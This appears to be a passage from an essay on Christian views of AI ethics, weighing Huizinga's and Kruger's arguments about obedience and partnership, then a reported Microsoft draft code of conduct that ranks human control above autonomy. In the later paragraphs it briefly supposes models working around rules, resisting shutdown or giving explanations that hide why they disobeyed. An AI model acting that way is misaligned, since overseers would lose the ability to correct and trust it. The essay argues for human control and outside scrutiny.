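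Huizinga has good evidence that principles alone are too weak. In a survey by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, 68 per cent of 602 technology experts and others expected that most AI systems would not follow ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030. She has much less evidence that Christianity would do better. She interviewed 21 Christians working in or around technology, starting with founding members of AI and Faith, where she was on the board. They could explain what they believed, but nobody compared the systems they built with those of their secular colleagues. She says she set out to present a perspective, not to prove it right.

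Huizinga's account of sin also makes the claim harder to defend. If everyone is fallen, Christian developers will give in to the temptation of profit too, and they'll need audits and laws as much as anyone else. She accepts that laws are necessary. Her most practical proposal is that people should always make the final decision where a case needs judgment. That rule could restrict or end some hidden uses of AI in lending, and a secular regulator could adopt it immediately.

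### Partners of God and servants of people

The religious half of Kruger's AI and Faith essay on machine learning starts from the pastor Christopher Benek's remark "We are God's AI" and applies Kruger's contrast between servant and partner to people. For centuries, he writes, Christians tended to see God as an absolute monarch who demanded unquestioning obedience. Religious leaders abused this view, because followers who can't tell the leader from God will obey both blindly. Kruger asks what would happen if people saw themselves as God's partners instead, and whether God might be waiting for them to take responsibility for their part. He adds that the partnership would not be equal.

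The point about abuse is strong and doesn't depend on the computer metaphor, which is less helpful. Kruger describes a partnership between "two intelligent beings who have separate wills", but the Pong program had no will of its own. Programmers also can't always tell why a learning system made its move, so the metaphor implies that God can't always tell why people act as they do. Kruger doesn't mention this implication, which most Christians would reject.

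Partnership and obedience are compatible in Christian teaching. In John's Gospel, Jesus tells his disciples that they are his friends if they do what he commands. He then says that he calls them friends and no longer servants, because a servant doesn't know what his master is doing. This supports Kruger's objection to blindness, but not a general preference for partnership over obedience. Huizinga, who also calls human beings God's "original AI", ranks divine intelligence strictly above human and human above machine.

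Kruger does not say whether machines should be less obedient to people, but the question has become practical. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called a constitution of sorts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the models that Microsoft develops from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

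This needn't make a model a blind servant. It could suggest a better method, point out a mistake or decline to help with a crime, and still stop when told to. That would be an unequal partnership, which is the only kind Kruger defends between people and God. We also have good reason to expect more obedience from machines than from people. A person who disobeys a bad order can explain herself and take the blame, but a model's explanation may leave out why it actually disobeyed, and it can't bear responsibility in the same way. Microsoft's ordering seems right until developers can check a model's judgment much better than they can now.

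Kruger's worry about abusive leaders still applies to the people who control AI models. A model that obeyed whoever controlled it would be very useful to a dishonest executive or a repressive government, and might lack the conscience that sometimes makes a human follower refuse. Human control therefore protects the public only if someone outside the company can find out what its models are being told to do and stop it.
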